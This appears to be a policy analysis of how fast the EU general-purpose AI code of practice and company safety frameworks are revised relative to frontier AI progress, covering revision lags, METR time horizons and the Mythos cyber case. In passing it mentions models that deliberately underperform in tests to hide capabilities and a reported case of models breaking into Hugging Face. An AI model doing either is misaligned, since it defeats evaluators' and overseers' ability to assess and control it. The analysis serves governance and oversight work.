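The Commission has not specified whether the AI Office must start or finish a review within two years. If the office must finish the first review by July 2027, a 12-month process should have begun in July 2026, while a five-month process could begin as late as February 2027. A deadline for finishing would bring the first revision forward but not change the long-run average lag, because reviews would still start 24 months apart.

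The estimates are too low if a review ends without a revision. The first review is especially likely to end that way, because in July 2027 the AI Office will have had enforcement powers over new models for only 11 months and will have none yet over older ones. Ofcom had similarly little experience with the telecoms code when it found no need for an update in 2024. If the AI Office reached the same conclusion and then waited for the next scheduled review, the lag for a change in July 2026 would grow to between 41 and 48 months.

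The table also covers only the time until the Commission approves a new text. A company that takes six months to sign adds six months to its own lag, plus any time it needs to put the new measures into practice.

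## How requirements change while the text stays the same

Much of the GPAI code's safety and security chapter can require companies to do something new without being rewritten, although the estimate of 17 to 24 months assumes that a rewrite must come first. For example, the European Commission's text requires signatories to run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of their models. A company that repeated the best tests of July 2025 unchanged on a new model in December 2026 would probably fall short, even though the code's wording is the same.

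A requirement can change in several ways while the text stays the same. The text can refer to something outside itself, such as the best current methods. Regulators and courts can interpret the text in light of its purpose, and regulators can publish guidance on what it means. The text can also require companies to write their own safety plans and keep them up to date.

### The best current methods

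A state-of-the-art clause requires the best current methods without listing them. It is an open standard in Kaplow's sense, so it stays current but leaves companies less certain of what they must do.

The chapter's glossary distinguishes the state of the art from best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best at a given time. The state of the art goes further, to "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". The difference matters because the industry has perhaps 5 to 15 companies, which could keep best practice from advancing by not improving their methods. A better test from a university laboratory can raise the chapter's requirement before any company uses the test.

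If a research group found a way to detect models that deliberately do badly in tests to hide what they can do, a company planning an evaluation would have good reason to adopt it, because the chapter calls for state-of-the-art techniques against this kind of deception. The company might also have to update a Model Report it had already sent to the AI Office. These reports explain why signatories consider a model's risks acceptable, and signatories must update them if something seriously undermines that explanation. The chapter gives a marked improvement in evaluation methods as one example.

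The company initially decides which methods qualify. It has to record its reasons and show the record to the AI Office on request. The Office can disagree, but it has to ask for the record and know the research well enough to judge it. The chapter also accepts a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

A clause cannot supply a method that has not been invented. The chapter partly addresses this with a separate rule that a company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for the weaknesses of its tests. The less reliable the tests are, the wider the margin should be.

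Some of the chapter's details are fixed. For example, companies must protect their models against, among others, outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. If AI tools let ten people do the work of fifty, that definition will understate what such a group can do. The chapter also requires companies to consider other attackers they expect to face, which partly makes up for this.

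### A capability that the chapter does not name

According to the recitals that introduce the chapter's commitments, readers should interpret every measure in light of its objective, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. One stated reason for this "purposive interpretation" is the speed of AI development.

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Suppose a company discovers that its new model can trigger bank failures by coordinating trades across thousands of accounts. The model persuades nobody and breaks into nothing, so none of the four clearly applies. The company would still have work to do:

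1. It lists the risks the model could pose to public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, among other headings. The chapter's examples include risks to economic security.
2. It decides whether the new risk is systemic. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely.
3. If so, it describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
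4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and reassesses the risk before going ahead, and holds the model back from the market if necessary.

The company would also have reason to reassess its general safety plan, because the model's capabilities have changed materially. None of this requires an amendment to the code first.

The requirements for unnamed risks are still weaker. In the second step, the company can conclude that an unnamed risk is not systemic, but it must treat the four named risks as systemic. It must also define measurable tiers of capability for the named risks, while for other risks it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Adding a fifth risk to the list would therefore make the requirements for that risk stricter.

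OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the company's plan under the code, covers only the four named risks. This suggests how much the list matters, although OpenAI may have looked for a fifth risk and found none that qualified. The summary's treatment of harmful manipulation is a clearer cause for concern. The chapter requires measurable tiers for both cyber-attacks and manipulation, but the summary sets out three for cyber-attacks and none for manipulation, where it describes OpenAI's approach as "exploratory". The full plan, which the AI Office can read, may contain more.

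Purposive interpretation applies from the first day, but a company may wait years to learn whether a court agrees with its reading, as happened with the American law on computer crime. Until then, companies have most reason to follow the AI Office's reading.

### Guidance between revisions

The recitals also say that the chapter should be read "in accordance with any AI Office guidance" on the AI Act. A company that signed in 2025 has therefore accepted that later guidance can affect what its commitments mean. The AI Office would need a new signature for a new version of the code, but not for new guidance.

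The Office discusses such questions with companies in the Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission, the signatories set up this group to apply the code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that at the meeting on 17 July 2026, the Office explained how data on the use of released models could help companies assess risks that earlier tests had missed. The Office also went through what companies should publish about the web crawlers that collect their training data.

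The most important subject at the meeting was "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. The argument is that one more such model adds little to the danger. The safety chapter has no specific rule for this situation and allows companies to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The AI Office said companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

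That answer came a year after the code was published, well before any revision could have given it. Companies learned from it that the Office will neither forbid the clauses nor routinely accept them. But CADE's summary doesn't define what counts as exceptional, and a statement at a meeting is easier to withdraw or dispute than a published text.

In its October 2026 study of who should manage systemic risk, the European Commission interprets the code more systematically. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of each measure, and applies the EU principle that a rule should have practical effect. The relevant measure divides the work into four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is adequate.

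This part of the chapter has its own small safe harbour, which presumes that a company has allocated the responsibilities properly if it follows a detailed model. Under this model, for example, the executive in charge of monitoring risk at a larger company must not also run research or product development. The study's checklist could gain similar weight in practice, even without formal status. Parrillo found that American firms that deal repeatedly with the same officials seldom treat guidance as optional, and the few companies in the Taskforce also deal repeatedly with the same officials.

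### Plans that companies write and update

The code leaves the largest share of its detail to the companies. Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework that explains how it assesses risks, when it considers them acceptable and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far.

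Measure 1.3 tells companies how to keep this document current. A company must reassess its framework every 12 months, counting from the release of the model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own compliance with it, will no longer be adequate. The measure gives three examples of such grounds:

- the company is changing how it develops models in a way that could make the risks unacceptable;
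- a serious incident or near miss, involving its own model or a similar one, suggests that the risks are already unacceptable;
- a model has gained new capabilities, or existing safeguards have become less effective.

The company then has to judge whether the framework suits both its current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months. It must also list any times it departed from the framework and explain why. If the framework needs changing, the company must update it without undue delay and add a changelog that gives the version number, the date, and how and why the text changed. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

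If a company relied only on the yearly assessment and took one month to redraft, the lag would average seven months and never exceed 13. The examples of early triggers should shorten the lag further. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, its competitors had reason to ask whether their own similar models posed the same risk, and they did not have to wait for the AI Office to open a review.

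The company approves its own framework, and the AI Office receives the document and must raise any objections afterwards. Under the FDA's predetermined change control plans, by contrast, the regulator authorises the plan before the company can use it.

### The published version histories

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote safety frameworks before the code existed, and the published versions show what companies do when they can change the rules themselves. These documents are separate from the frameworks the code requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that other documents will cover legal requirements that differ from the policy. OpenAI (2026) also keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the document it wrote for regulators.

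| Version | Date | Days since previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | – |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Tighter: new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Looser: full evaluations every six months instead of three |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Tighter: new threshold for help with weapons development. Looser: no promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
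| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Looser: a security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Tighter: regular risk reports and public safety goals. Looser: no unconditional promise to stop |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Mostly clarification |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Tighter: a trust that helps govern the company can request outside reviews |
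| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised threshold for novel weapons; direction unclear |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Tighter: the company must disclose redactions. Looser: fewer employees see full reports |
| OpenAI 1 (beta) | 18 December 2023 | – | – |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | 484 | Tighter: covers misaligned models inside the company. Looser: may release models it rates as high risk |

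The eight intervals between versions of Anthropic's policy average 128 days, but the median is about 44 because four of the revisions came within 134 days in 2026. The pace then slowed, and Anthropic's policy page (2026), updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current 147 days after it took effect.

Classifying the changes as tighter or looser takes some judgment because half of Anthropic's revisions tightened some requirements and loosened others. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed work and left teams too little time to improve their methods. This reason is sensible, but Anthropic was extending a deadline it had missed.

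Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the largest change. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

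Anthropic kept narrower promises to delay its work. One applies if it has a clear lead over every competitor, and another applies if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. Version 3.0 also introduced public risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine but do not replace the original promise for someone who relied on it.

OpenAI has changed its framework less often. It called the first version "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023) but took almost 16 months to replace it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) promised stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models in internal use but complained that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

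Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had loosened the framework in several ways. The company had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. It would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. It also moved political manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service. Thirteen months later, harmful manipulation reappeared in the document that OpenAI wrote partly for the EU code, which names that risk. An outside code can thus lead a company to restore a subject it has dropped, although OpenAI still had no tiers for this one.

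Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its first two revisions came in February and September 2025, each seven to nine months after the previous version. The September version added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

### When a finding changes the requirement

Because these frameworks link safeguards to thresholds, a company's duties can also change between versions. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the framework's critical level for cyber-attacks. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the finding meant it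 needed stronger safeguards.

OpenAI had begun changing its safeguards while apparently still applying the framework of April 2025, which was then 504 days old. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was working on a replacement and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

Something similar happened at Anthropic. In a securities filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which covers AI that doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based the decision on its overall progress and the models it expected to have, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Under version 3.4, a heavily redacted risk report needs a full outside review if it covers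 a model past this threshold.

It is less clear whether that duty has begun. A day before the filing, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it called this assessment uncertain. A company can therefore meet a threshold as a whole before any of its released models does.

Counting versions also misses changes in supporting documents. Anthropic keeps its safety goals in a roadmap separate from its policy. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 October 2026 the company removed a goal it had completed almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal system at least as good as hundreds of outside testers at getting past the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and removing it left the policy unchanged.

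### Who can check a moving requirement

One objection to this flexibility is that companies end up defining the standard they have to meet. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good test case. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI progress stayed at a constant pace, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later considered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

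Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and had proved hard to define. A suspicious reader could conclude instead that the company changed the threshold because it was close to reaching it. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the threshold supports the company's explanation, since a company trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to announce that. Outsiders could compare the two explanations only because Anthropic had published the change and its reasons, and METR had published a different view.

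Competition could also raise the standard. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive to adopt, though it won't necessarily delay its models to do so. The EU code's state-of-the-art clause goes further because it covers research in general as well as what the companies do.

A public changelog is most useful for small revisions. In its changelog, Anthropic explains the five main changes in version 3.4 one by one, but covers version 3.0 in two sentences and a link to a blog post. The company also publishes marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.4, but not for 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a comparison would not have helped much, but this left the most important change the hardest to trace. Under the EU code, companies send the changelog to the AI Office. They have to publish only a summary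 of their framework and its updates, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

An outside assessor with access to internal evidence can challenge a company's judgment but may be unable to show the public why. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose where redactions had mattered, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

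The regulator, the AI Office, is better placed because it receives unredacted frameworks. It can also order recalls and demand information and access to models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It will probably struggle with the amount of reading. If 15 companies revised their frameworks as often as Anthropic revised its policy between February and July 2026, the Office would receive about three new versions a week. Most companies will revise less often, but the experts who wrote the safety chapter already thought the Office had too few technical staff.

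Vague duties are also hard to enforce. An inspector can easily check whether a company encrypts its models with at least 256-bit security, as the chapter requires. But to show that an evaluation fell short of the state of the art, the AI Office would have to identify a better method and show that it was available and suitable at the time. The company's duty to record its reasons makes that easier, because the company cannot invent a justification after a dispute begins. Nobody yet knows how well the clause will work in a contested case.

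Guidance also raises a concern about who has a say. Academics and civil society groups helped draft the code, but the Taskforce consists of the AI Office and the companies that signed it. When the Office told the companies how it viewed marginal-risk clauses, it was deciding how much danger a company may add because a rival has already added some. People outside the industry have at least as much at stake in that decision as the companies do.

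## Revision intervals set against frontier AI progress

Anthropic has revised its own safety policy at a median interval of about 44 days. Public bodies and the groups that write codes with them have taken far longer between revisions. The table below pools the intervals from telecoms security, data protection, online safety, medical device software and general-purpose AI. A plus sign marks a version that had apparently not been revised by 5 December 2026, so its interval is at least the figure shown.

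| Field | Document | Completed intervals (months) | Age of unrevised version (months) | Process time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms security | UK security code | 43 | 5+ | 11 |
| | Ofcom resilience guidance | 21 | 27+ | – |
| | Ofcom supervision statement | – | 36+ | – |
| Data protection | ICO data sharing code | 125 | 62+ | 27 |
| | ICO anonymisation guidance | 148 | 20+ | 46 |
| | ICO AI guidance | about 30 | 45+ | – |
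| Online safety | Ofcom illegal content code (users' posts) | 18, 1 | 1+ | 15, 16 |
| | Ofcom illegal content code (search) | 18 | 2+ | 15 |
| | Ofcom children's code (users' posts) | 15 | 1+ | 16 |
| | EU disinformation code | 44 | 54+ | 13 |
| | EU hate speech code | 104 | 23+ | – |
| | Australian disinformation code | 22 | – | – |
| Medical device software | FDA, software documents | 217 | 42+ | about 24 |
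| | FDA, cybersecurity | about 108, 21 | 17+ | about 60, 15 |
| | FDA, decision support | 39 | 11+ | – |
| | FDA, change plans for AI | – | 24+ | 20 (first version) |
| | EU guidance on device software | 68 | 18+ | – |
| General-purpose AI | GPAI code | – | 17+ | 12 (first version) |

Process time here starts with the first public draft, consultation or official proposal, so it excludes earlier private work. The table omits technical standards and three reissues that changed little: the disinformation code's new legal status in 2025, and the latest versions of FDA's guidance on cybersecurity and on change plans.

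| Field | Completed intervals | Range (months) | Median (months) | Process time, range (months) | Process time, median (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms security | 2 | 21–43 | 32 | 11 | 11 |
| Data protection | 3 | 30–148 | 125 | 27–46 | 37 |
| Online safety | 7 | 1–104 | 18 | 13–16 | 15 |
| Medical device software | 5 | 21–217 | 68 | 15–60 | 24 |
| All | 17 | 1–217 | 39 | 11–60 | 16 |

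The process times cover revisions only, and count an amendment to two codes once.

The sample is small and hand-picked. Ofcom, the ICO and FDA issued 12 of the 18 documents, and most are prominent enough for outsiders to trace their histories. A single document can also change a field's result. Without the data sharing code, the data protection median would fall from 125 months to 89. The differences between fields are therefore weak evidence about which regulators revise faster.

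The overall median of 39 months leaves out the 17 unrevised versions. Including them with the Kaplan–Meier method raises the estimate to 68 months, but a slightly different sample could have put it at less than four years, because the estimated share of versions still unrevised is 52% after 44 months and does not fall again until month 68.

Revising the GPAI code every two years would be quicker than ten of the 17 completed intervals. The revision process itself might take five to 12 months, judging by the code's original drafting, but only the telecoms code had a revision that took less than a year.

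### How researchers time AI progress

Comparing these intervals with AI progress requires a measure of capability that changes fairly regularly over time. The best known is the task time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays specialists, mainly in software, to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

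GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. That figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) over the whole period it covered and 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. The newest models have since become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In May, little more than three months after introducing the enlarged set of tasks, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, METR researchers reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment,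 Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The pace may also have increased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (uncertainty range about 1.3 to 3 times). Because that estimate uses a different index, it does not give a new doubling time for the horizon.

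Scores on a fixed test can rise faster still. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment in it, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The standard score doubled at least six times in eight months, but it cannot double again because the scale ends at 100%.

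Epoch AI, a research group, avoided this problem by expressing progress in months. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and fitted a linear trend to results since early 2025. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). A regulator relying on the trend would have expected a model this capable around November 2026.

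The estimate mainly concerns exploits, which are ways of using a known flaw to break into a system. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Companies with access to it reported many more flaws, but they were spending far more on the search.

### How much a measure grows between revisions

If a measure doubles every *d* months, then over an interval of *I* months it grows by:

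growth factor = 2^(*I*/*d*)

Over two years, a doubling time of seven months gives roughly 11-fold growth, and a doubling time of four months gives 64-fold growth. METR's estimated doubling time of 130.8 days gives about 48-fold growth.

| Interval | Growth if doubling takes 196.5 days | Growth if doubling takes 130.8 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 7 times |
| 16 months (median process time) | 5.6 times | 13 times |
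| 24 months (longest gap between GPAI code reviews) | 13 times | 48 times |
| 39 months (median completed interval) | 66 times | 540 times |

An error in the doubling time matters more over a longer interval. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. Even a 10% error in either direction would change the two-year factor from 48 to about 34 or 74. If the doubling time halved, the factor would be squared, to about 2,300.

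The time horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that changes every model's horizon by the same percentage leaves the doubling time unchanged, so the growth factor can be fairly reliable even when the horizons are not.

### Why a score can grow faster than the risk

A 48-fold rise in the time horizon does not make a model 48 times as capable. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a temperature scale does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found an example in METR's data. For AI systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

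METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's real-world figure and 41 times Google's. The gap was also widening, so the growth factor itself may overstate progress on ordinary work.

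Risk depends on a model's capability, who can use it, what safeguards it has and how well possible victims can defend themselves. A small gain in capability can matter a great deal if it lets a model complete an attack it could previously only almost complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated attacks on computer networks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of them in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed every time.

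Rules go out of date in steps rather than steadily as AI improves. Suppose a code tells companies to tighten security once a model can complete a 20-hour hacking task. If the best model improves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks, the rule is as useful as before. If it then reaches 40 hours, the rule takes effect as intended. The rule becomes obsolete only when nearly every new model passes 20 hours, because the threshold then no longer separates dangerous models from ordinary ones.

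### Which provisions go out of date first

**Named tests** probably have the shortest useful life. METR's enlarged task set could no longer reliably measure the longest horizons after about three months, and ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to largely solved in eight months. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top of two established hacking tests, Cybench and CyberGym. A code that prescribed such a test could require companies to keep running it long after every serious model had passed. The GPAI code mostly avoids this by listing types of test only as examples and requiring state-of-the-art methods.

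How long a numerical threshold stays useful depends on what it measures. Thresholds set at a fixed amount of money or computing power gradually become less meaningful as costs fall. A deadline for companies to report an incident, set in days, can stay useful for much longer.

A threshold can also change without a revision. The GPAI code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download, so more models qualify as downloadable models improve. The exemption makes sense for preventing theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one they could download. But a model's security requirement can lapse without any regulator deciding that it should.

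**Lists of risks** last longer because they describe kinds of harm, not levels of performance. The GPAI code's entry on cyber-attacks mentions automated discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits, the two abilities that drew attention to Mythos nine months later. A list fails when an unexpected harm appears, and the code's open-ended duty to look for other risks is a weaker substitute.

Process duties, such as testing a product, keeping records or investigating failures, can last for decades, and FDA's 2005 guide to software documents lasted nearly that long. These duties fail when companies change the way they work. The GPAI code, for example, requires a full risk assessment at least before a company places a model on the market. If a company used its best model internally for months before releasing it, the full assessment would come late, although the code also calls for lighter tests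 during development.

This ranking rests on a few examples, and the provisions that last longest also tend to tell companies least.

### The compute threshold

The AI Act itself contains the best-known number in the EU's rules, a training threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than this poses systemic risk. The European Parliament's research service describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Training compute measures capability only indirectly, but it is convenient because a company can estimate it before testing the model.

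In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of the code's safety chapter warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. Their statement, in the European Commission's text of the chapter, cites estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold, and can afford four times as much computing each year. It will cross the threshold in about 20 months, even if its models are no closer to the frontier than before. The AI Office would then receive detailed reports on models that add little risk.

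The threshold can also miss dangerous models. As training methods improve, a company can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a model below 10^25 may come to match an earlier one above it. Raising the number would reduce unnecessary reports but make this problem worse. The chairs suggested several alternatives:

- a quick procedure for a company to show that its model does not pose systemic risk;
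- thresholds that take capability into account;
- a statement of enforcement priorities limiting the duties to risks specific to frontier models.

Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold without a new Act, through a delegated act. Parliament or the Council of member states can block this form of secondary law, normally within three months. Companies do not have to sign the amendment, so in that respect the threshold is easier to update than the voluntary code.

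By early December 2026, 17 months after the warning, the Commission had apparently not used this power, although EU lawmakers had amended other parts of the Act in the meantime. Waiting is partly justified, because a new number could also go out of date and a capability threshold needs tests that remain informative. Neither reason explains delaying a faster way to contest the presumption.

### Mythos as a test case

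Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 271 days after the GPAI code was published. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found it a step up from earlier frontier models, with significant improvement on multi-stage simulated attacks. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes an earlier jump in February with Claude Opus 4.6, so the model was not a complete surprise.

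Anthropic had signed the code, so it already had to treat large-scale cyber-attacks as a systemic risk, protect the model against theft and go ahead only if it judged the risks acceptable. Several more specific provisions also suited a model of this kind:

- The company had to define at least one tier of hacking ability that the model had not reached, and estimate when its models would get there. An estimate based on Epoch AI's trend would have been about seven months late.
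- Its tests had to include open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected abilities.
- Its safeguards had to suit the way it released the model. Limiting access to vetted users is one of the safeguards the code suggests.
- Once it learned that a model had contributed to a serious cybersecurity breach, it had five days to report to the AI Office, or two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

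Anthropic's main precaution, which closely resembled the code's suggestion, was to offer the model to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first. The code may not have caused this decision, since Anthropic had its own policy and commercial reasons to be careful.

A revision could fill two gaps in the code. The code lets the company decide who receives early access, so a European hospital or electricity supplier has no right to be among the vetted users. It also makes the full report on a model due when the model is placed on the market, and it is unclear whether a preview for selected partners counts. If it doesn't, the AI Office may have had to wait for a wider release to get the report, although it could ask Anthropic for information before then.

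The code could not address two other problems. Epoch AI's count of serious software flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The code applies to AI developers, so it cannot require software companies in general to fix flaws faster. The other problem was enforcement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) dates the start of the Commission's enforcement powers to 2 August, 117 days after the announcement of Mythos.

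On this evidence, the claim that codes cannot keep pace is too broad. The code covered the new capability in its general duties and its list of risks. It lacked specific rules for limited releases, which became important only once a company had a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. Mythos is a fairly easy test, because the drafters had expected AI to become better at hacking. If a sudden advance had come in an area they had not named, the code would have relied much more on each company's judgement.

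A revision to fill the two gaps would have taken effect long after the announcement:

| Start of revision | Process time | New text ready | Time since Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5 months | September 2026 | 5 months |
| April 2026 | 12 months | April 2027 | 12 months |
| April 2026 | 16 months (median of the pooled revisions) | August 2027 | 16 months |
| July 2027 (scheduled review) | 5 to 12 months | December 2027 to July 2028 | 20 to 27 months |

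The first three rows assume that the AI Office decided to act at once, and all four leave out the time companies would need to sign and comply. Even the fastest revision would have come after Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modestly stronger model, in June. By September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra had reached the company's own critical level for cyber-attacks.

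## Ways to shorten the lag, and their costs

Regulators outside AI have sometimes changed their rules in days, while even a light revision of the GPAI code would probably take about five months. They have done it by skipping consultation, setting review dates in advance, or keeping technical details in a separate text that is easier to amend.

### Emergency amendment

The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, an industry body, writes the security standard for companies that handle card payments. It usually revised the standard every 36 months, according to Channel Post MEA's *An Introduction to PCI DSS 3.1*. On 15 October 2014, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2014-169*, researchers disclosed POODLE, an attack on an old version of SSL, a protocol that encrypts data sent over the internet. An attacker could use it to decrypt the cookies that keep people logged in and then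 take over their accounts.

*PCI Council Publishes Revision to PCI Data Security Standard* (2015) announced the revised standard on 15 April 2015. The revision no longer accepted SSL, or early versions of its successor TLS, as strong encryption, and gave companies until 30 June 2016 to stop relying on them. The update lag was 182 days from POODLE, but a year from April 2014, when the US standards institute NIST found SSL and the first version of TLS unsafe.

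Most of the previous version had been mandatory for only three and a half months, and the law firm Ropes & Gray called the new one "an unusually quick follow-up" in *PCI SSC Releases Version 3.1 of Data Security Standard* (2015). In December 2015 the council postponed the deadline by two years, to June 2018. Its general manager, quoted in Professional Security's *PCI DSS deadline back to 2018*, said the switch was technically simple but "a lot of business issues surfaced". The council's *Bulletin on Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2015) still required new systems to use safer encryption immediately, and payment processors to offer it by June 2016. Many existing systems could keep using the old encryption for more than three and a half years after POODLE.

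The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can act faster through airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains that the agency normally proposes a directive and considers comments before deciding. If the work cannot wait 60 days, the agency can adopt the directive first and take comments afterwards. It issues an emergency directive for immediate dangers.

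In early November 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo plane lost its left engine during take-off in Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed. On 8 November, while investigators were still looking for the cause, the FAA banned MD-11s from flying until their operators had inspected and repaired them by a method the agency approved. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the FAA estimated that the ban affected 109 American aircraft and said it had no definitive data on the cost. The agency called the ban an interim action and invited comments only after imposing it.

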